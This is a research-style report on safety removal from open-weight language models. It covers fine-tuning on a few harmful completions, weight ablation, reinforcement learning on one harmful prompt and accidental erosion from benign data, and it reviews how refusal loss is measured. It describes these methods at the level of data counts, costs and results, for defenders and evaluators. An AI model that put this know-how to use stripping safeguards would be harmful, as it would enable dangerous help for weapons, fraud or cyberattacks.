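# What resources an adversary must hold to strip safety behavior from a model

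## What safety removal is and what it can require

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a network. Safety removal is a lasting change to a model after which it answers requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Methods of safety removal differ in the written examples, model access, computing power, money and expertise they require. How well a model's safety behavior (its trained response to dangerous requests, chiefly refusal) holds up therefore depends on who is trying to remove it. An adversary is anyone who wants the model without that behavior, whatever their skill or means, from a bored student to an intelligence service.

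### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, and they determine what it does with any input. Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections. For each correction, a training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one (the loss, L), calculates how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers L. A weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The slopes ∂L/∂w for all the weights together make up the gradient.

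Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest round of training. The network learns from billions or trillions of examples, and training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, since the training text includes virology papers. The base model does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

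Models learn the habit of refusing in later training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual order of this training using the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Developers first fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, in this case carefully written ideal answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the second model scores them, and training shifts the weights toward answers that score well. Each stage can teach the model to refuse, since the ideal answers can include refusals and the human raters can prefer refusals to compliance.

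None of this requires the model to forget anything. The score depends on the answer alone, and a model can earn a high one by declining to use what it knows. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have great difficulty taking it out afterwards. This is the main reason that safety removal can be cheap. An adversary who wants a dangerous answer does not have to teach the model chemistry, only to undo a comparatively thin layer of later training. (Some developers try to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start, in which case removal yields a willing model with less to tell.)

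Fine-tuning has also become less demanding, because it no longer has to adjust every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on. For example, a table of weights W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B with 1,000 rows and 10 columns and A with 10 rows and 1,000 columns, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 20,000 numbers, 2% of the original million. Hospitals or law firms can use LoRA to adapt a general model to their own documents, and it works equally well for an adversary who wants to remove safety behavior.

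### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Refusal is a property of the weights, but commercial services usually add other protections around the model that are easy to confuse with refusal. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. In such a system, a classifier, a separate program that labels text as harmful or harmless, may check each request and answer. Staff may also monitor use, and the provider may ban accounts. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides protections into three kinds. System safeguards stop threat actors who already have access from getting harmful behavior out of the system, access safeguards stop them from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear. AISI also advises developers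 to state which threat actors their safeguards must stop, but many claims about "safe" models omit this.

How much of this survives depends on how the developer releases the model. Users reach a hosted model only through a provider's service, so every request passes through any safeguards the provider has installed. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. The developer can publish a classifier alongside them, but Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Monitoring and bans also fail because they need control over access, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. That leaves the model's own refusals, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone with the weights.

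A provider can also correct a hosted model after release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Defenders also have reason to worry about what open-weight models can do, because AISI's tests in mid-2026 put the leading ones only 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted models on cyberattack tasks.

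### Removal and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a forbidden answer from a model without changing its weights. For example, the user may rephrase the request or break it into harmless-looking steps. NIST classes jailbreaks separately from what it calls fine-tuning circumvention, in which the attacker changes the model's weights to remove refusal. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and excludes prompt-only attacks.

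The distinction between jailbreaking and removal matters because an adversary pays for removal once, whereas a jailbreaker has to supply the trick with every request and risks failure each time. Some jailbreaks work across many requests, but the provider of a hosted model may notice the pattern, block it and train the next version against it. If a removal costs F and a jailbreak costs c per successful answer, removal becomes cheaper after F/c answers, leaving aside the cost of running the model. Someone who wants a single answer may never reach that point, but someone building a criminal service on the model passes it quickly and can also distribute copies of the modified model.

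In a border case, an adversary leaves the stored weights unchanged but alters the model's internal activity each time it runs. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which compares attacks on 21 open-weight models, classifies this as tampering, along with changes to the weights. It belongs with removal when the alteration is built into the running model and works on whatever the user asks.

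Sometimes neither is necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. An adversary has little reason to remove refusals this weak, and a defender should know that before trying to make them harder to remove.

### The resource profile

A resource profile is the list of what a removal method needs. It has six entries: data, access, gradients, computing power, money and skill.

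Data usually means harmful completions, which are written examples of a model complying with a dangerous request. Hossain and colleagues note that fine-tuning can suppress refusal with only a few of them, and the number researchers have needed has fallen since 2023. Other methods work with benign data, which contains no dangerous requests or answers, and some use no training examples of compliance. On a provider's fine-tuning service, the examples must also pass the provider's screening, so a small set that looks innocent may be harder to obtain than a large set that does not.

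Access to a model ranges from typing into an application to holding weights that anyone can download. Between these are a programming interface, which lets software send requests, and a fine-tuning service, which accepts training data and produces a modified model that stays on the provider's machines. NIST classes both fine-tuning services and downloadable weights as "model control" because both let an outsider modify the model's parameters. A provider can inspect the data customers upload for fine-tuning, but nobody inspects what people do with downloaded weights on a private computer, which makes the two very different for a defender. Stealing a hosted model's weights would give an adversary the same access as downloading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it judged that security at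 some companies may not withstand sophisticated attackers.

Gradients are listed separately because otherwise similar methods differ in whether the adversary must compute them. All the fine-tuning described so far depends on gradients, and computing them requires the weights and considerably more memory than running the model. When an adversary uses a fine-tuning service, the provider computes the gradients. Refusal ablation, often called abliteration, suppresses refusal by editing weights or internal activity without any training. A defense that makes gradients less useful may therefore not affect some adversaries.

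An adversary needs computing power to change the model and then to run it. For a very large model, running it can be the tighter limit, although discussion tends to focus on changing it. A modified copy is useless to someone who cannot run it, but cloud companies rent out suitable machines. Both tasks take very little computing power compared with pretraining. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and an adversary who starts from the finished model pays only to alter it.

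Money overlaps with the other entries because it buys chips, data and labor, but it deserves its own entry because an adversary has one budget for everything. If a method requires $150 of computing and $100 of data, a person with $200 can afford either but not both.

Skill is the hardest requirement to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to strip an open-weight model, and that the worry is highly motivated actors. Yet skill is also the requirement that others can most easily meet for an adversary. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone who downloads one needs only the means to run it. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research center at the US Military Academy, reported finding almost no guardrails in the abliterated models it tested in a pilot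 study. Hosting sites can delete such copies, which hinders casual users, but a determined person may find the files elsewhere.

### The last open method

A method is open to an adversary only if they meet every requirement in its profile at the same time. They can remove safety behavior if at least one method is open to them. A defense therefore stops an adversary only if it closes every method open to them.

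Security engineers have long reasoned this way. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) drew attacks as branching diagrams with two kinds of junction. At an AND junction the attacker must complete every step, so the costs add up. At an OR junction any one branch is enough, so only the cheapest counts. The cost of the whole attack is therefore that of the cheapest method, counting all the steps it requires. In Schneier's example, an employee will sell the combination to a safe for $20,000. If the owner raises the employee's pay until the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because having someone threaten the employee is then cheaper.

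An invented case shows how the same rule applies to a model and why the answer can differ between two people with equal budgets. A developer has released a model's weights and also offers a fine-tuning service for it. A hobbyist and a specialist each have $300 and a set of harmful completions, and they differ only in skill.

| Method | What it needs | Hobbyist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the downloaded weights | Weights, harmful completions, $200, basic skill | Open | Open |
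| Edit the weights without training | Weights, $50, expert skill | Closed by skill | Open |
| Fine-tune through the provider's service | Account, disguised data, $1,000, expert skill | Closed by money and skill | Closed by money |

Now the developer makes the model more resistant to fine-tuning, which doubles the price of fine-tuning to $400. Neither person can afford it any longer. The hobbyist had no other method, so the defense has worked completely against them. The specialist switches to editing, which costs $50, and has lost nothing. A test that measured only the rise in the price of fine-tuning would show the same success in both cases.

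The table also shows that withholding the weights would achieve the most for its effort, because the first two methods both require them. If the developer had never released the weights, neither person could have used either method, and the only remaining option would be the service, which neither can afford. The hobbyist's exclusion from the second method could also end without any action by the developer or the hobbyist. If a stranger publishes a simple program for editing the weights, that method will require only basic skill, and the hobbyist will be able to use it.

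Experiments support the emphasis on the single weakest point. Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which were variants with extra defenses, and tuned each attack to each model. For every model, at least one attack sharply raised harmfulness while largely preserving the model's abilities. Averaging over attacks can make a model look more robust than its worst result shows. The average is informative about an adversary who has to search for an attack that works, but the worst result is the better measure for one who can mount all nine.

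Any judgment that a model is safe from a given adversary covers only known methods, and Schneier concedes that an analyst may always have forgotten one. The judgment also goes out of date as methods become easier. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, as Casper and colleagues put it. Developers of these models can at most hope to make removal too onerous for some adversaries, so it is important to specify which ones.

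### Trades between requirements, and removal by accident

An adversary can substitute some resources in a profile for others. An adversary with money can hire skilled people and rent chips. LoRA is a slightly more sophisticated method that needs much less memory. Someone without harmful completions can write them, buy them or generate them with another model that no longer refuses. A single method may therefore have several profiles, and a defender who checks only the published one may wrongly conclude that an adversary lacks the necessary resources. Access to the weights of a well-guarded hosted model is the hardest resource to replace. Even so, a fine-tuning service may let an adversary modify the model without that access, and an attacker with a state's budget might steal the weights.

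Safety removal also happens without any adversary. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals as a side effect. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on purely benign samples could compromise the safety of models that had already been through safety training. Fine-tuning can also make some models start refusing innocent requests. The likely cause is that the same weights serve many behaviors, so a correction aimed at one disturbs others.

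Fine-tuning can remove safety behavior by accident, which makes it harder to police. A provider that screens uploads for dangerous content will pass a data set that contains none, but training on it may still weaken the model's safety behavior without the provider or the customer wanting that. A regulator who finds a stripped model in use cannot infer from its behavior that someone stripped it deliberately. The company that adapts the model is often best placed to catch the problem, by repeating the original developer's safety tests on the adapted model before deploying it.

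## How to tell whether safety behavior has been removed

Whether $50 of computing removed a model's safety behavior can depend entirely on what counts as removal. In *GRP-Obliteration*, a Microsoft study of removal methods, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a public copy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B whose refusals had been removed by refusal ablation. The copy answered harmfully at least 96% of the time on three sets of harmful requests and 70% of the time on a fourth. On a fifth set, which grades the quality of the answers, it scored only 18 out of 100. Its average performance on ordinary tasks had not fallen, so general damage does not explain the gap.

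### Counting refusals

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Early studies estimated it by string matching, in which a program searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it counts some failed attacks as successes and misses some successful ones.

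Keyword matching can miss answers that warn and then comply. The keyword list in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, includes "illegal", "dangerous", "harmful" and even "is not", so an answer that warns that something is illegal and then explains it in full would count as a refusal. Keyword matching can also make the opposite error and count gibberish as compliance, because gibberish contains no apology.

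In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five people rate 1,361 answers for harmfulness and compared automated scores with the median human rating. String matching overstated harmfulness by a net 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of jailbreak methods tended, if anything, to be the reverse of the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

### Grading the answers

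Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Computing it requires a judge, usually a second language model that reads each request and answer and labels the answer harmful or harmless. A judge can recognize compliance behind a warning, but someone still has to decide how to count partial answers. The human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, used five levels and counted the top three as harmful. The lowest of those three covers answers with some relevant information and heavy caveats. This cutoff disregards warnings, which seems right because an adversary can ignore them, but it also lets a vague half-answer raise the success rate as much as a complete one.

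Graded scores keep that difference. StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, consists of 313 harmful requests and an automated evaluator that gives each answer a score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The evaluator rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 5 for being convincing gets (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. A refusal gets 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both qualities. A model's overall score is an average, which is easy to misread as a success rate. A score of 0.75 could mean that the model answered three quarters of the requests perfectly and refused the rest, or that it answered all of them fairly well.

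In the comparison with human raters, StrongREJECT was off by only 0.01 on average. A later independent study, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), ran six evaluators on the same two sets of human-labeled answers. StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0% accuracy, behind JADES, which divides each request into weighted sub-questions and scores them separately.

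A high StrongREJECT score is weak evidence that a model could help with a difficult weapons project. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that publishing a model's answers would not spread dangerous information. A high score therefore shows that a model will answer harmful requests and can handle fairly easy material.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

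A convincing answer can also be false. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, warned that jailbroken models often invent facts or give instructions that would not work, and urged evaluators to focus on answers that are correct and usable. Many evaluators still don't do this. For example, the labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately ignored technical accuracy, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would never run.

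Directly checking the accuracy of harmful answers is difficult because few evaluators can test instructions for a bomb. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems. They then applied eight jailbreaks and graded the answers. Every jailbreak got past the refusals to do math, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss that measuring refusals alone would have missed.

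Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. A defender should therefore not count on jailbreaks to make a capable model useless. These figures don't carry over directly to safety removal, because the adversary can then ask plain questions and any loss of capability comes from changes to the weights.

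### Why utility needs a limit

Training harsh enough to remove refusals can also damage a model's other abilities. In TamperBench, the comparison of attacks on 21 open-weight models described earlier, Hossain and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker maximizes harmfulness and ignores everything else. One fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam across 14 subjects with ten options per question, so guessing would earn about 10%. The resulting model scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but had lost most of the knowledge and reasoning that would make it useful to an adversary.

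Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general abilities. For each pair of model and attack, they try 40 combinations of settings, discard any that lower the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and report the highest StrongREJECT harmfulness score among the rest. Qwen3-8B, for example, must keep at least 53% accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The 10% limit is a matter of judgment, and relaxing it to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models.

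Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on various forms of harmful material. Two use benign data to imitate accidental removal, and the ninth alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90 under their worst attack and averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks.

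The choice of attack made only a modest difference, so an adversary with the weights and harmful data does not need to pick the best one. The most effective attack, which trains the model to respond to a built-in jailbreak, averaged 0.84 across models, and the two weakest of the six harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged 0.76.

Interpreting these final scores requires the starting scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before any tampering and 0.90 afterwards, so much of its final harmfulness was already present. A model like this has less safety behavior to remove than its final score suggests.

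The results may also understate what a careful attacker could do, because the search targeted the most harmful settings and applied the utility limit only afterwards. Someone who searched for harmfulness and utility together might find better combinations.

### Multiplying success by utility

Russinovich and colleagues handle the same problem by multiplying attack success rate by normalized utility to get a single score. Normalized utility is the changed model's score on ordinary tasks divided by the original model's score, so 1 means no loss. The combined score is meant to penalize methods that raise the success rate by degrading the model.

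Their results for Google's Gemma3-12B show how the penalty can reverse a ranking. The table compares refusal ablation with a small-scale version of their own training method, using averages over their five safety and six utility benchmarks.

| Model version | Attack success rate | Normalized utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| After refusal ablation | 88% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
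| After training | 76% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Refusal ablation's success rate is 12 percentage points higher, but its overall score is 0.02 lower, a difference too small to settle which method is better. The ablated model lost most on school math problems, where it fell from 87% to 67%, and on a test of truthfulness, where it fell from 61% to 39%. The choice also depends on what the adversary wants, since someone writing threatening messages might not care about the loss in math.

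The same case shows a weakness in limits that rely on one utility test. The ablated model dropped only from 72% to 68% on MMLU, the older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, so it would have passed a 10% limit on that test despite its losses elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues checked their own choice of MMLU-Pro and found that when scores on it fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of math, coding, conversation and instruction following did too in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports treating a large drop on MMLU-Pro as a sign of wider damage, but it does not rule out damage that MMLU-Pro misses.

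Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its capability score can mislead, because a ruined model can still score above zero on multiple-choice tests by guessing. A capable model that often refuses can also get the same product as a damaged model that rarely refuses, so an evaluator should publish both factors.

### Weak settings and small models

A poorly configured attack will make almost any model look robust. Hossain and colleagues ran a fine-tuning attack both at full strength and in a deliberately weakened form. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without added defenses, scored 0.39 under the weakened attack and 0.83 under the full one. A developer who ran only the weakened attack might have concluded that the model resisted removal fairly well.

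In published results, this fault usually shows up as a single reported run, or as a low score that rises sharply once another team tunes the attack. TamperBench has a mild form of it. Its attack on internal activity took so much compute that the researchers used one fixed configuration instead of searching for a better one, which may partly explain the attack's comparatively weak results on the 7-to-8-billion-weight models.

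Small models can also look resistant to tampering because they are less capable. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion weights, had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 on StrongREJECT, against 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. The smaller model was about as willing to help, refusing 12% of requests against 10%, but its answers were less specific and less convincing. When a model has both a low harmfulness score and a low refusal rate, the low score is a sign of limited ability rather than safety.

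Most of TamperBench covers models with at most 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no harder to strip of safety behavior. Under one harmful fine-tuning attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart. A second attack produced 0.88 on Qwen3-32B and 0.89 on Qwen3-8B. The tests covered only two large models, with fewer trials, and the leading open-weight models are larger still.

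### Narrow benchmarks and unequal attempts

A broken model can appear thoroughly unsafe on a single benchmark. Russinovich and colleagues tested an ablated copy of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral reasoning model whose MMLU score had collapsed from 71% to 24%, about chance level. Its attack success rate was still 96% to 98% on three safety benchmarks, but below 1% on the other two. The same automated judge produced all three high figures, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent results would be. When benchmarks disagree this widely, as they also did for GPT-OSS-20B, evaluators have reason to read the model's answers.

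A test may wrongly suggest that safety behavior has been removed because some of its prompts are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 prompts labeled harmful and found that some asked for nothing more harmful than tips on using adult dating apps. Answering these does not show that a model has lost any safety behavior. A sign of this problem is that the original model answers many of the prompts before anyone has attacked it.

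The number of attempts per prompt matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak got 392 tries per request and the other got one. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability 1% on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. In their own test, an unmodified Llama 2 model with its randomness turned up answered 83% of the 160 prompts at least once in 50 tries. An evaluator who gives the modified model many attempts and the original only one will therefore conclude that safety behavior was removed even when nothing has changed. The evaluator can use one attempt or many, since real adversaries do retry, as long as both models get the same number.

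### Judges that nobody has checked

Every success rate inherits the errors of its judge. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, c the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate an evaluator can expect to measure is then

measured rate = c·α + f·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally unsafe systems appear different. Suppose half of each system's answers are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems. If it catches 90% of the harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 0.60. If it catches 76% of the harmful answers from the other system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.46.

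Errors by an LLM judge are especially likely to distort a test of safety removal, because the test compares a model before and after a change that may also alter how the model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 0.24. Judges also recognize explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

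Researchers disagree about how accurate judges are overall. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. But it included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Mu found much higher accuracy, but with large differences between judges. On the harder of the two test sets, about a third of the answers that one widely used judge counted as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels. These results suggest that judges handle clear cases well but are unreliable on the borderline answers that often decide a comparison.

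Searching makes the problem worse, because the more answers or settings an attacker tries, the more likely it is that the top result scored highest because of a judge's mistake. In one comparison in the audit, an attack that samples thousands of answers had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. TamperBench keeps the best of up to 40 results, so it may have a milder form of this bias. When Hossain and colleagues scored their models with a second version of the StrongREJECT evaluator, the average under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.76 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The main patterns stayed the same, but a score such as 0.74 is meaningful only for the judge that produced it.

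Evaluators can correct for the judge's errors by having people label a sample of answers from both the original and the modified model, including answers the judge called harmless. Adding more judges is not a dependable alternative, because the audit found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The labels give c and f for each model, from which the evaluator can calculate the true rate, α = (measured rate − f) / (c − f). In the example above, this gives 0.5 for both systems. Most developers can afford the labeling, since Souly and colleagues had a budget of $2,500 for their 1,361 answers.

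## How much harmful data an adversary needs

The amount of harmful data needed to remove a model's safety behavior fell from about a hundred written examples in 2023 to a single question in 2026. Training a model to behave safely takes far more data. Meta used about 100,000 examples in the safety training of its Llama 2 chat models, and in October 2023 two research teams undid that training with a hundred examples or fewer.

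### From a hundred completions to ten

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful completions. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions that they should have refused, while the fine-tuned ones answered 98% to 99.5%. The test questions came from three categories of harm that the training examples did not cover, so the models had learned something more general than answers on particular topics. The training examples were all in English, but Llama 2's violation rate also rose from about 19% to 98.5% on questions in Chinese and to 92.5% on questions in French.

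Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Its violation rate rose from 0% to 93% with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with 500, so most of the effect came from the first 50. Its average score on six tests of ordinary ability fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1.

Other language models wrote the questions and answers for the hundred examples, and the researchers checked them and made small corrections. An adversary copying this approach in 2023 would have needed access to a model that would answer the questions, but no expertise in weapons or fraud.

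In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on as few as ten harmful completions. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, counting an answer as harmful only if a judge model gave it the highest harmfulness rating. Ten examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Using a hundred examples added only 3 points. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model was harder to change. Its share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with fifty, after which more data made no difference.

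Ten harmful examples were enough to strip safety behavior from one model and were roughly half as effective on the other. The difference between ten and fifty examples hardly matters to a defender, because one person can write either number by hand.

### One harmful prompt and no answers

Harmful answers are usually harder to obtain than harmful requests. Russinovich and colleagues developed a training method, GRP-Obliteration, that doesn't require the adversary to supply answers. It uses the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use to reward refusals, but rewards compliance instead. The researchers trained each of 15 models, ranging from 7 to 20 billion weights, on a single request for disinformation.

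Training on the smaller set of harmful requests produced an average combined score for attack success and utility of 79% across the 15 models. Training on a larger set raised the score only to 81%. Refusal ablation averaged 69%, and a method that prunes safety-related weights averaged 58%, though it did not run on the Ministral and GPT-OSS models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal ablation, because the ablated models were copies that other people had published and not tuned for this test.

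Retraining GPT-OSS-20B on one prompt made it answer many kinds of harmful requests. On Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories, the share it answered harmfully rose from 13% to 93%. The share was at least 60% in every category, including terrorism and violent crime, although the training prompt had asked for neither. On StrongREJECT, which grades the quality of answers, the retrained model scored only 46%, though this was well above the ablated copy's 18%. The retrained model's low score suggests that many of the answers counted as harmful on Sorry-Bench were not very good.

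The method spares the adversary from finding or writing answers. Training still involved harmful text, because the model itself wrote many answers to the one prompt and a judge model scored them. Repeated sampling and the judge replaced the labels, so the adversary needs less data but more computing power and a second model. In Microsoft's experiments, the judge was a hosted commercial model. An adversary who copied this setup would send harmful answers through another company's service, where someone might notice. Running the judge on the adversary's own machine would avoid this.

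The prompt was still harmful because it asked for something that safety training is meant to prevent, although Microsoft (2026) calls it relatively mild since it mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The only harmful data an adversary needs for this method is therefore one question, which almost anyone can think of.

### What harmless data does

Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken refusal, but the results vary much more than with harmful data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. The models' harmfulness rates rose by 11 to 26 percentage points, far less than with harmful completions.

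*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports that some harmless examples weaken a model's safety behavior much more than others. The researchers looked for the most damaging ones by measuring which resembled harmful completions in either the internal activity or the weight changes they produced in the model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred examples selected this way raised the attack success rate to 71%, compared with 13% for a hundred random examples from the same collection and 66% for a hundred openly harmful completions. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or math problems, and random math problems did more damage than random general instructions.

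This result still depended on harmful data, because the selection used ten harmful examples along with access to the model's internals. An adversary who has both can usually fine-tune on harmful examples directly, so the method makes sense mainly for someone whose training data will be inspected. Examples selected with the 7-billion-weight model also made a 13-billion-weight model from the same family more harmful, so an adversary need not use the target model itself to select them.

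The findings of two studies from late 2026 conflict with parts of this account. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless data sets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instructions caused most of the increase. Math and medical questions mostly caused none, although math raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

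Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that the examples did not need to be carefully chosen. Training on a hundred harmless examples raised attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%, and random examples did about as much harm as those predicted to be the most or the least damaging. The most likely reason this conflicts with He and colleagues' result is that the two studies started from different models. Guo and colleagues used models given safety training in a research setting, on roughly 10,000 examples in the main analysis, whereas He and colleagues used Llama 2, which Meta had trained much more heavily. Light safety training may fail after almost any further training, while heavier safety training may fail only after training on the most damaging examples. Neither study tested this directly.

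The table gives attack success rates before and after training on harmless data. The studies used different judges and requests, so small differences between their rates mean little.

| Study | Harmless training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | General instructions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | General instructions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
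| He and colleagues | 100 random instructions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 13% |
| He and colleagues | 100 selected instructions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 71% |
| Cao and colleagues | Math or medical questions, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | General or coding instructions, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Cao and colleagues | General or coding instructions, all weights | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% |

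Studies disagree about whether training on math data weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of a defense, reports that LoRA training on math problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of problems and saw almost no change. Training choices probably explain the difference. A company that fine-tunes a model on math cannot assume from either result that its version will be safe.

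A model whose safety behavior has partly eroded answers more harmful requests than before but still refuses many of them, whereas a model whose safety behavior has been fully removed refuses very few. In Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after fine-tuning on benign data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The researchers searched for the settings that did the most harm, so the 0.35 is not a typical result of innocent fine-tuning.

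Harmless data can still come close to full removal, as the bottom row of the table shows. The 84% there is higher than the 0.35 in TamperBench partly because the scoring differs. Cao and colleagues counted any compliance and read only the beginning of each answer, while StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague and unconvincing answers. Chance also contributes to the gap, since repeating the same training with a different random starting point changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

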